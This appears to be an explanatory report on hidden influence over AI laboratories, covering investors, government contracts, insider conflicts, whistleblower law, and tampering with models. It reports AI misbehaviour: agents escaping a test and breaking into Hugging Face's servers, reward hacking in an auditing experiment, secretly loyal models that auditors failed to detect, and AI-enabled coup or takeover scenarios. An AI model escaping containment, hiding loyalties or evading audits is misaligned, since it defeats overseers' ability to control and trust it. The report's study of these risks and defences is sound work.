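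Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through the cloud companies. In 2025, 47% of its sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* reports that the share, with Microsoft included, was about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. Its customers are less concentrated, as the five largest provided about 25% of revenue over those nine months and none provided more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

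Anthropic depends less on new investment than these numbers might suggest. At the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so no single investor could quickly leave it short of money. Besides buying computing from the three cloud companies, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. SpaceX develops the rival Grok models, so its right to end the contract gives a competitor some leverage over Anthropic.

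### FTX and the Gulf states

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Sam Bankman-Fried ran, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he noticed warning signs and gave FTX non-voting shares and no board seat.

These terms limited Bankman-Fried's influence, but they did not let Anthropic choose who would own the shares next. After the collapse, FTX's administrators had to raise as much as they could for its creditors. In 2024 they sold most of FTX's stake of about 8% for a reported $884 million, as recorded in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A second sale that year brought the total to about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, although Anthropic had reportedly ruled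 out Saudi money on national security grounds.

Gulf state funds have since invested directly in the laboratories. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's state fund joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without this capital. He disliked that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but thought it very difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He proposed seeking purely financial investments that gave the funds no control.

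Amodei also raised a serious objection to his own plan, which was that the prospect of more money in later rounds gives a fund soft power, and the largest sums might come with requests attached. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to any requests, and to refuse them if they came. But by then the company might have signed computing contracts expecting the money to continue, which would make refusal expensive. Critics could also call the plan hypocritical, since Amodei had argued publicly that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

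A stock market listing doesn't necessarily reveal all of a company's large investors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's prospectus does not individually name shareholders who own less than 5% of the company and are not selling shares in the offering. At the planned valuation of about $1.4 trillion, a state fund could own nearly $70 billion of shares and remain unnamed.

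### The state as a customer

Governments can also put pressure on an AI company by buying from it. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department. The company later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, after the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

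Anthropic lost the contract because of the designation, but the contract was small compared with its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The designation also let the department forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the ban applied to some of Anthropic's most important partners, though only in their defence work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government on one designation, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. The majority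 did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority said it did not dispute the San Francisco decision, which remained in force. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review.

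Any customer may turn down a product whose limits it dislikes, and a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can alter a system it relies on. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could buy for defence work. A laboratory that saw this may drop its own restrictions without being asked.

### What anti-bribery law covers

Bribery law covers few of these kinds of influence because most involve no payment for a corrupt act. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. Officials can include employees of state-owned companies and funds, so a laboratory could break the law by paying a manager at a state-owned fund in Abu Dhabi to support its next funding round. The Act doesn't cover a foreign fund bribing one of the laboratory's executives, although other US laws may.

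In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, subject to exceptions. That June the department issued new guidelines that give priority to bribery that involves criminal cartels, threatens national security or takes business from identifiable American companies. The guidelines also require senior officials to approve new investigations. Congress did not change the Act, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring bribery charges, so a later administration could still prosecute a payment that the current one would ignore.

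The UK Bribery Act 2010 covers bribes between private businesses as well as bribes to public officials. Under section 7, a company that does business in the UK commits an offence if an employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Under government guidance, these procedures should be proportionate to the risk and include commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, checks on business partners, training and regular review. In 2018 a jury rejected this defence from Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had reported the bribes itself but had few written controls.

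One such control is a gift register, in which staff record what they accept or refuse, who offered it and who approved it. The register is useful only if someone compares it with the company's contracts, for example by checking whether a manager who went on a chip supplier's golf weekend later chose that supplier. Section 7 covers only bribes paid on a company's behalf, so if the manager takes a bribe, he commits an offence but the company does not commit the Section 7 offence.

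### Contract terms that limit a backer

An ownership cap limits the size of the stake an investor can build. Infobae reports a cap of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. According to Clubic, Amazon's cap applies to the conversion of its notes, which may explain how its total stake could reach 14.7%. According to the filing, Amazon "has elected not to waive" its cap. If an investor can waive its cap on its own, the cap gives the laboratory little protection.

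Under a standstill clause, an investor agrees that for a fixed period it will not buy more shares, seek board seats or campaign against the directors. The clause mainly protects the company from a takeover, and does not normally stop an investor that is also a supplier from raising its prices when a contract ends.

Buying from several suppliers addresses that problem more directly, because a threat from any one of them is then weaker. It costs money, since engineers must adapt the laboratory's software to different chips and the laboratory may lose bulk discounts. It also works less well if the suppliers share an interest. For example, Anthropic's three cloud suppliers all have an interest in selling their own models.

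Non-voting stock keeps an investor out of board elections but does not affect its power as a lender, supplier or reseller. Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic. However, NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Amazon can also see some of Anthropic's prices and decide which customers get scarce chips.

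Amazon and Google hold non-voting Class N shares, which gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a state fund could acquire voting power by buying them. Delaware law also normally lets holders of non-voting shares vote on a charter amendment that would harm the rights of their class. Amazon and Google would together own about 65% of the Class N shares, enough to block such an amendment if they voted together.

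## How do insiders' conflicts of interest stay hidden, and who can report them?

An insider can profit from an AI laboratory's spending by owning part of one of its suppliers. Suppose the research director owns 20% of a data-labelling firm, and the laboratory pays that firm $10 million for work worth $7 million. The extra $3 million goes to the firm's owners, and her share is $600,000. Nobody has bribed her, and the payment appears in the laboratory's accounts as an ordinary invoice.

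She may gain far more from a contract at a fair price. If investors raise their valuation of the firm from $1 billion to $1.5 billion because a famous laboratory is now a customer, her stake gains $100 million. The laboratory loses only if another supplier would have served it better, but its board may never hear of that supplier if she recommended this one.

### Checking a related-party transaction

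Boards normally check a related-party transaction in four steps. The insider discloses her interest, including its size and anything she holds indirectly. She then recuses herself, which should mean that she neither votes on the deal nor argues for it beforehand. Directors who have no stake in the deal and don't owe their positions to her compare the price with rival bids or an outside valuation. They then decide whether to approve the deal.

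These checks depend on the disclosure, because directors won't look for a conflict they don't know about. Comparing prices can reveal the $3 million overpayment but not the $100 million rise in the value of her stake. To account for that gain, the directors have to ask whether they would have chosen this supplier if she had owned none of it.

Under section 4958 of the US tax code, an insider who receives more from a public charity than she gives in return owes tax on the difference, called the excess benefit. If a charity pays its chief executive's software firm $1 million for a system that similar firms sell for $600,000, the excess benefit is $400,000. The chief executive owes 25% of that, or $100,000, and must return the $400,000 with interest. If she doesn't return it in time, she owes another 200%, or $800,000. Directors who knowingly approved the deal owe 10%, capped at $20,000 per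 transaction, so here they would owe $20,000 between them instead of $40,000.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) presumes that a price was reasonable if directors without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS can still rebut the presumption with its own evidence. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, face a stricter rule that bans most sales between the foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price.

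Delaware relaxed its rules on conflicts of interest in companies in March 2025. If a director or officer has an interest in a deal, the courts will now generally not intervene once a majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the important facts, have approved it in good faith. An informed vote of the disinterested shareholders has the same effect. Without either, the deal can still stand if it was fair to the company.

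The bigger change concerns deals with controlling shareholders. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that judges would defer to such a deal only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders had approved it. Now one of the two approvals is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. The law also defines a controller as someone who has a majority of the votes, can elect a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and the power to run the business. A founder with 30% of the votes is therefore not legally a controller, even if the other shareholders are too scattered to outvote her. The same reform mostly limits shareholders to inspecting formal records, such as minutes and board papers, so they are less likely to find emails in which an insider lobbied for a deal.

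### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund from its launch in late 2021 until March 2024. OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, but Altman raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). The initial $175 million came from OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft, and NDTV reports that OpenAI was not an investor. The fund had more than $325 million in gross assets by the time Altman gave it up, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 transferred control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021.

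The person who controls a fund normally takes a share of its profits. OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that the arrangement had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz. Altman testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had never received any money from the fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

OpenAI said in 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name was the quickest way to get it running. Altman gave a different reason in court. He said he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that having anyone else in the role would have caused "adverse tax consequences". Both reasons may be true, but neither explains why a temporary arrangement lasted more than two years.

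Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, has said that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the fund. If she is right, the first step of the standard check failed. Even if he never earned anything from the fund, he had control rights over it and could choose which start-ups received money carrying OpenAI's name.

### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Altman's other investments involve much more money. During the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* in The Indian Express. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences,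 which works on ageing.

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. OpenAI agreed a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, so a 10% rise in its value would bring him $320,000. The same percentage rise in his Helion stake would bring him $170 million. Helion has no revenue and has yet to build a working power plant, so its value depends on investors' expectations, which a contract with OpenAI could change a great deal.

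Altman's testimony describes how the Helion deal came about. He first invested in the company in 2015 and was friends with its founders. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He chaired Helion's board until he stepped down in March 2026, as the companies explored a larger deal.

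On this account, Altman recused himself from the decision but not from the recommendation. That is a weak form of recusal, because the directors first heard the case for Helion from their chief executive, who owned a large part of Helion. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. If so, the directors who approved the deal knew about the conflict. It is not publicly known whether they compared Helion's terms with those of other energy suppliers.

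Molo also said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" when he led talks on a content deal with Reddit in May 2024. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company listed earlier that year, though he had sold them by the end of 2025. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", but board approval does not make leading the negotiations a recusal.

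Some of the claims against Altman go well beyond this evidence. Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its planned stock market listing, and in a version of their letter they accused him of "a history of self-dealing". James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, said he wanted to ensure that charitable money was not raising the value of companies in which insiders held stakes. He also requested the records of an audit committee that OpenAI set up to review such conflicts after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. These letters contain requests and accusations but no findings. Altman denies wrongdoing, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's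 *Live updates*.

The attorneys general also argued that because Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, his financial interests are only partly aligned with the company's. Bebchuk and colleagues' model of minority controllers supports this point. An executive with no stake in the company loses no money when it overpays a firm he partly owns, so only his duty, his reputation and the board restrain him.

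Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he has a small indirect stake. The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo challenged him for leaving it out, and Altman acknowledged in court that he had it through the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. His statement may have been accurate about shares in his own name, but a useful disclosure form would also ask about interests held through funds.

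It is unclear whether the charity tax would apply if OpenAI overpaid one of these companies. The tax covers payments by a subsidiary only if the charity owns more than half of it, by votes or by value. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, but it owned only about 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring. A stock market listing would do more to expose such deals, because listed companies must disclose related-party transactions above $120,000.

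### Exit agreements that kept former staff quiet

Employees often know about a conflict before outsiders do, but OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. It asked them to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the company units they had already earned as pay. For many employees, this equity was worth far more than their salary.

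Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose his equity. Vox published the terms that May. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from the promise. It backed down because of the press coverage, and the law offered "scant protection", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* in Tech Policy Press.

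OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat could work without being carried out, because few people would risk most of their savings to find out whether the company meant it. Such a clause also helps hide conflicts of interest unrelated to safety, since a former finance employee who had seen a suspicious contract would have had the same reason to say nothing.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to waive federal rewards for reporting and to get the company's consent before speaking to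 regulators. SEC rules forbid companies, whether listed or not, from obstructing such reports.

Current staff had trouble speaking up too. The inquiry that cleared the way for Altman's return to the board in March 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share relevant information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

### Whom the law protects

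California was the first American state to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

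The employee can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with authority to investigate. The company cannot use a contract to stop her, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully prevent such a report today. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts can order the company to stop the retaliation and pay her legal fees, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

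Critics think SB 53 leaves out too many people and too many risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, writes that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts had included unpaid advisers and contractors, whom laboratories often hire to attack a model before its release. The law also sets a high threshold for harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the incident.

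Self-dealing almost always falls outside SB 53. For example, the law would not cover a purchasing manager who discovers that an executive secretly owns part of a chip supplier, because her job is not to assess catastrophic risks and the contract endangers nobody. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reasonably believes that the deal broke a law and reports it to a public agency or a superior, but it may not help if the deal broke only company policy. Federal law also protects employees who report tax violations, and an excess benefit at a charity could be one. If the company is listed, another law protects employees who report securities fraud, which could include hiding a large related-party deal from shareholders.

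The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people, including contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. A whistleblower can go straight to a regulator, and if her employer then penalises her, it must prove that it did so for reasons unrelated to her report. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports. However, the directive covers only certain fields of EU law, so a director's private deal with a supplier may fall outside it.

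The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (US Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover dangers to public safety as well as breaches of federal law, which would meet the main complaint in the 2024 open letter. Workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay if the company retaliated. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. Twenty-two organisations have urged that committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would do little about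 self-dealing unless the deal broke a federal law in the course of developing or using AI.

### Company policies and the people who used them

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can go to a manager, the legal or personnel department, or an anonymous hotline. The policy covers breaches of law and company rules in general, so a hidden conflict of interest would qualify. Since October 2024, Anthropic has also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its main safety document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the officer in charge of the policy, or to the board if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. That promise addresses the problem with OpenAI's exit agreements,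 but it does not mention concerns about money.

When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, compared seven of them in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders therefore could not check whether staff at the other six could report an executive without going through that executive.

There is little public evidence of how well these channels work, and most of it comes from disputes at OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case, based on a letter by 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right,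 employees could raise concerns but nobody had to act on them.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The House Democrats' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at another safety organisation.

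OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, but did not say what it was. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they say they coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outside groups.

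Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But if it won't explain which conversations broke its rules, the remaining staff may avoid even conversations that its policy allows.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers for contacting METR, because its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. They would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for warning their managers about a catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway, and it could hardly do that without giving its reasons.

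## Can someone gain hidden control through the AI system itself?

An AI company's share register, which lists who can vote for its directors, doesn't show who can change its models. An engineer who owns no shares may be able to edit the instructions that a chatbot follows in every conversation. If the chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and one in a thousand concerns a particular politician, the engineer can alter 100,000 answers about that politician every day. Slanted answers are harder to notice than a slanted newspaper article because each user sees only their own conversation, while newspaper readers can compare the same text.

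The quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before each conversation. Changing the model's training takes more time and skill but is harder to detect, because the effect is spread across billions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Someone can also gain power without altering the model if they alone can use its strongest version.

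This power matters more as people rely on AI for their work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Laboratory staff might use a model to review code, summarise safety tests and draft board papers. Whoever controls that model could influence what the directors know, even without attending board meetings.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

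In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new instruction in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX). The instruction told Grok to ignore any source saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could find it because xAI let them read the prompt.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reports, so xAI's existing review step failed. The prompt also told Grok never to display its instructions, which Babuschkin said was a precaution against accidentally including them in answers, according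 to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot began bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa even when users had asked about something else. X users again noticed before xAI said anything. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of the company's internal policies. xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

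This time the employee had bypassed the review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that nobody could edit them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI did put the prompts on GitHub, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms. In July 2025 outsiders could see there that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Grok praised Hitler in public posts soon afterwards, and xAI removed the line. Publication helped outsiders follow what had happened, but the company had made this change itself, so a rule against unauthorised edits would not have prevented it. Outsiders can't tell from GitHub whether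 xAI enforces its review rule or still has the monitoring team.

Published prompts also do not show how a model was trained. In the same month, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had built it, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

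None of this shows that Musk controls Grok's opinions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok has often contradicted him, for example on immigration and transgender issues. The two unauthorised edits were crude, which is partly why users found them so quickly. A change that slightly altered the tone of answers about one company could have lasted much longer.

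### From a biased chatbot to a coup

In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help. A president who orders troops to close parliament depends on soldiers who may refuse, and on officials who will keep the government running afterwards. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, he may no longer need those people's consent.

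This helps a small group only if the AI systems obey that group. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader might openly deploy systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law or his office. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty to a particular person or group before other people adopt the system. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. The most likely plotters are therefore heads of state, military leaders and the executives of AI companies.

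The argument holds only if AI becomes good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires, institutions give it real power, and no rival has systems strong enough to resist. A country with several equally advanced laboratories would be harder to capture than one where a single laboratory was far ahead. Armed forces might also keep people in charge of weapons because they fear this kind of plot.

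Another objection is that the AI might not obey the plotters either. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a successful coup would suggest the AI had done what its user wanted, since the user would have gained power. But the commenter also thought that an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust it and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. The plotters might therefore fail, but that would be little comfort to everyone else if the AI took power instead.

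Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. History supports the claim that coups need cooperation, and the Grok edits show that one employee can change a widely used system. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because laboratories use new models internally before they release them. Nobody has shown that AI could replace an army or a civil service, and unless it can, a plotter still needs many people.

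The strongest version of a model may also be more capable than its public description suggests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can do more if its user gives it extra computing power, better tools or restricted data. An executive who can run a thousand copies of a model for a week, with access to the company's private data, has a more powerful system than a customer with a monthly subscription. A safety test of the basic model may not measure that difference.

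Davidson and colleagues suggest giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems, so that none can gain a decisive lead. This conflicts with another aim of safety policy, keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who might misuse them. A reasonable compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and outside safety researchers some supervised access, without releasing everything to the public.

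### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. A model that openly recommends its maker's products doesn't qualify. The summary adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose, so Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views was not a secret loyalty if xAI's explanation is true.

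A model's hidden loyalty can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one fixed action in specific circumstances, such as praising a certain company when a certain subject comes up. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation to help the person or group it serves, and would choose for itself how to do so.

Researchers have built only narrow loyalties into AI models. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did this with openly available models and then had auditors question them. With a realistic amount of access, the auditors could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. It is not yet known whether anyone could build a broad loyalty with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that current models lack the situational awareness,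 intelligence and agency to scheme for a hidden principal, though they thought this might change soon. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which makes their judgement about current models look less secure, even if those agents were not serving a hidden principal.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the model met three conditions. It would have to serve its principal as intended, hide this from its overseers, and be capable and widely used enough to make a difference. He thinks models already meet or nearly meet the first condition, and is least sure about the second. He expects them to meet the third when they can do AI research without human help, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

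Banerjee also argues that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than bad aims that a model has developed by accident. A secret loyalty must serve somebody, so auditors can test how a model treats the most likely candidates. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. An attacker is also unlikely to get into every laboratory, so a government could ask models from three companies to check each other's work. Investigators might learn to recognise the traces of an attack by staging one themselves. They could also search staff members' conversations with AI research assistants, since an attacker would probably have to ask one for help. Once they catch an attacker, they can bar that person from the industry.

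The last two defences are much weaker against the people Banerjee worries about most. A chief executive may decide who reads the conversation logs and who gets fired. Comparing models from different companies also stops working if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and four teams then investigated it without knowing this objective. The model was not loyal to any person, but auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would face a similar problem.

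Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. With only four teams, skill or luck could partly explain the result. But most journalists, customers and regulators have much the same access as the fourth team.

*AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 models with implanted behaviours, some obvious and some subtle, and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. The agent did best with tools that only let it question the model, especially when other AI models helped it write varied questions. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped, but several tools that had worked well on their own did not make the agent more successful. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each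 model.

This result does not necessarily contradict the Marks experiment, in which the team without inside access failed. The agent and the human teams audited different models, and the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Together, the experiments suggest that auditors should have as many kinds of access as possible. An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing in models that had them.

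### Logs, approvals and limits on access

Auditors may miss a hidden loyalty, so it is safer to stop people from planting one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting the computers on which companies train and run models, recording where training data came from, auditing finished models, and monitoring them in use. They consider all four measures seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure will fix this, because customers notice an outage at once but may never notice a tampered model.

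The simplest protection is a log that records who changed a prompt, a dataset or a model, and when. The log has to be tamper-proof, even against the people whose actions it records. If xAI had published such a log, outsiders could have learned whether a junior employee or someone senior made the May 2025 edit.

Companies can also require a second person to approve each change. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that staff ask a colleague for temporary access. Large technology companies already use this arrangement against outside attackers and their own staff. It makes it harder for an employee to make an edit alone, but the second person must understand the change and be free to refuse it. The February edit got past xAI's reviewers. If an executive asks for a change and can dismiss the person who approves it, the executive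 effectively makes the decision alone.

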